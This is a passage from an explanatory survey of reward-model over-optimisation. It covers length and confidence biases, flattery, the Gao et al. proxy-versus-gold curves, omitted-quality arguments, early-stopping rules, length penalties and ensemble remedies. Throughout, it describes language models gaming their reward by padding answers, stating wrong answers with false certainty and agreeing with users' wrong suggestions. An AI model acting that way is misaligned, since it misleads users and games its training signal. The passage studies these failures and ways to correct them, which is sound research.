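Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. They had a language model lengthen correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then measured how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one of ordinary length. The one older model did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones did worse, choosing the shorter wrong answer more often.

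All five reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. A language model trained with these reward models could therefore increase its reward by sounding more certain, without learning anything.

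In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of four reward models with those of people. They rewrote answers to increase one feature at a time, such as length or jargon, and asked three people to judge each pair. The reward models preferred the version formatted as a list 89.5 percent of the time, but people mostly preferred it too, so this was not much of an error. For jargon and vague claims, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time.

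Findings on flattery depend on the test. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, people chose the flattering answer about 50 percent of the time, reward models slightly less often, and general-purpose language models used as judges about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models side with a user who suggests a wrong answer. On questions the models could otherwise answer correctly, they did so 24 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the model.

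Written instructions do not reliably prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to judgements that Gemma, a Google language model, made by following the published principles for Anthropic's Claude. Those principles discourage flattery and excessive agreement, but the reward model gave such behaviour a positive coefficient.

### When the proxy score rises and the gold score falls

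A team can see that its model's answers are getting longer, but it can less easily tell when further training starts to make them worse. Asking people to rate answers at every stage would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

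They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

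Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. The starting model's average gold score is set to 0. The coefficient α describes how much the gold score gains from optimisation, and β describes how strongly the losses build up. Both are fitted separately for each method. The second formula does not hold when *d* is very close to 0.

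For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen for illustration, the results are:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), or 2.5, and choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 100. Gao and colleagues proposed their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

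Larger proxy models had a smaller β for both methods. Halving β in the example would double the best gold score, from 1.25 to 2.5. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely learned anything. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tested only two sizes of language model.

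Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Normally distributed noise in the proxy would not cause a fall. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

A simulated gold standard cannot show how far the original labels differ from what people want. If the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy that learns the same error will look accurate, and padding will count as an improvement in the experiment. The gold model may also wrongly score the unusual answers that heavy optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues add that the proxies may resemble the gold model more than they would resemble people. The curves are therefore good evidence that optimising a learned copy of a score can lower the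 original score, but they don't show when people would start to prefer the earlier answers.

The problem also affects methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these methods can over-optimise before finishing one pass through the data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

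### Qualities missing from the reward

A reward can also fail because it leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who values *L* qualities and a reward that covers only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). More of any quality is always better, but all of them draw on limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another. An optimiser rewarded only for the *J* qualities will take resources from the rest.

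Their example is a recommendation system, but the same arithmetic can also apply to a language model's answers. Suppose people value detail, friendliness, accuracy and openness about doubt equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The reward covers only detail and friendliness.

| Detail | Friendliness | Accuracy | Openness about doubt | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
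| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first because the starting answers have little detail, so giving up a little accuracy makes room for about seven times as much detail. The exchange is one for one when all four amounts reach 5. Each step after that does harm, but the reward rises throughout.

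Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at a final state, every omitted quality ends at its minimum. In the example, this lowers the true value by only a few points, because no quality can fall below 0. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the true value can fall below any level. The first is that at least one omitted quality can fall far enough, and the second is that moving far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce the second condition.

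The argument also assumes that the optimiser pushes the reward as high as it can go. In practice, training stops earlier, and some qualities support each other. For example, a reward for solving a user's problem will usually encourage accuracy even if accuracy isn't explicitly rewarded. Reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) questioned how far its results apply to real systems, according to a summary of the reviews from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

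Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to prevent the optimiser from changing the omitted qualities, which is difficult if nobody has listed them. The other is to update the reward regularly so that it always covers the qualities where a small increase in resources would add the most value. In the example, the designer would reward detail and friendliness at first, then stop or change the reward when all four amounts reached 5. The second remedy works only if the optimiser wastes no resources and makes changes slowly enough for people to react.

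### When to stop

If the designer cannot improve the reward, stopping training early can avoid the decline. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied this decline in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. They paired true rewards with proxies that resembled them to varying degrees. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder.

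Their geometric explanation represents every possible way of behaving as a point in a solid with flat faces, and each reward as a direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid increases both. When the agent reaches a face, it has to move along that face to keep increasing the proxy, which may reduce the true reward.

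Their stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two rewards. As optimisation continues, each unit of change in behaviour brings a smaller gain in the proxy. The agent stops when this gain falls below sin θ times its highest possible value. If θ is 30 degrees, it stops when the gain falls below half of that maximum. A designer who trusts the proxy less chooses a larger θ, so the agent stops sooner.

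The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but it guards against the worst true reward that θ allows, so it often stops training while the actual true reward is still rising. On average, this lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. If θ is too small, the rule no longer guarantees that a decline will be prevented. The calculation also can't be done exactly for language models, which have far too many possible answers. Developers can instead have people compare answers from successive stages of training, and stop when people no longer prefer the newer ones.

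### Penalising length

A more direct remedy is to subtract from the reward for each token. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty prevented the model from increasing its reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but the shorter answers won only 44 percent of comparisons with answers from normal training.

The researchers removed examples until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked better on one dataset, Stack, where the resulting model wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the normally trained model 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed.

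A length penalty can create another problem even when it shortens answers as intended. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against one of the newer reward models, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and repeating each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
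| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of a correct answer | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the model's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

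Lamparth and colleagues conclude that, once length was penalised, training raised the model's scores through confidence instead. This is plausible because expressing doubt takes words. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a 20-token caveat lowers the score by 1.6 points, and reward models already tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. But stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts, in which case the penalty was too heavy. Penalising unjustified confidence as well as length would help to separate these explanations.

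### Checking what the correction changed

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, but such a test cannot reveal this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the result can be the same whether the correction succeeds, goes too far or moves the problem to another feature, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. In their proof, they hold the reward model, the correction and the test answers fixed and vary only the starting language model. Different starting models move towards different answers during training, and the test set may contain none of them.

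A test can also measure the wrong correlation. One published correction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to a set of general questions. In training, however, a language model benefits from differences between answers to the same question. When Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same question, the four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had taken.

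Length-controlled comparison estimates how often one model would beat another if both wrote answers of the same length. This prevents a model from winning by padding its answers. Because the comparison uses answers from the trained model, it can also reveal a loss of quality that a fixed test would miss. It does not show whether the model has become more confident or more flattering, and it may remove credit for useful detail, such as the warning to turn off the water.

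Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such preferences. None gave enough evidence that it had removed one preference without strengthening another. They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the new answers as well as correctness. These tests can only detect a shift to a feature that someone has chosen to measure.

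Some corrections work better than a penalty. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separated long answers from short ones, and removed it. Among answers to the same question, the average strength of the link between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and length-controlled results improved for four of the five reward models. The same method failed for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems.

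Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery, because the models had not favoured these features more than people did before retraining.

### Several reward models and limits on change

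Combining several reward models, for example by taking their average or lowest score, can reduce over-optimisation without anyone having to identify the faulty feature. An answer that exploits an error in one model may score badly with the others. This works only for errors that the models do not share. Among the five that Fein and colleagues tested, the older model's bias towards length would partly offset the newer ones' bias against it. All five penalised expressions of doubt, however, so combining them would not remove that error.

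Limiting the KL divergence restrains every kind of exploitation but also restrains improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score that the model could reach at a given KL divergence. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. The limit can also fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. As Majka and El-Mhamdi note, Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, a language model can stay close to its starting point and still get an extremely high proxy reward but a low true reward.

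How far a model should move depends on how much its reward model has learned. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a rule based on *M*, the number of comparisons, and *K*, the limit on the KL divergence. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of ln *M* and *K*. Ignoring constants, going from 1,000 to 1 million comparisons doubles ln *M*, which justifies doubling *K* and raises the best possible gain by about 41 percent. The rule fitted their experiments closely, but these also used a 70-billion-parameter gold model instead of people.

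Developers can also collect new comparisons of the trained model's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same total change over *k* rounds would add β*d* ln *k* to the gold score, if α and β stay the same in each round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller and smaller gains. New comparisons can correct a reward model's errors about what people prefer, but if the judges favour long or confident-sounding answers, more of their comparisons will train the reward model to favour them more reliably.
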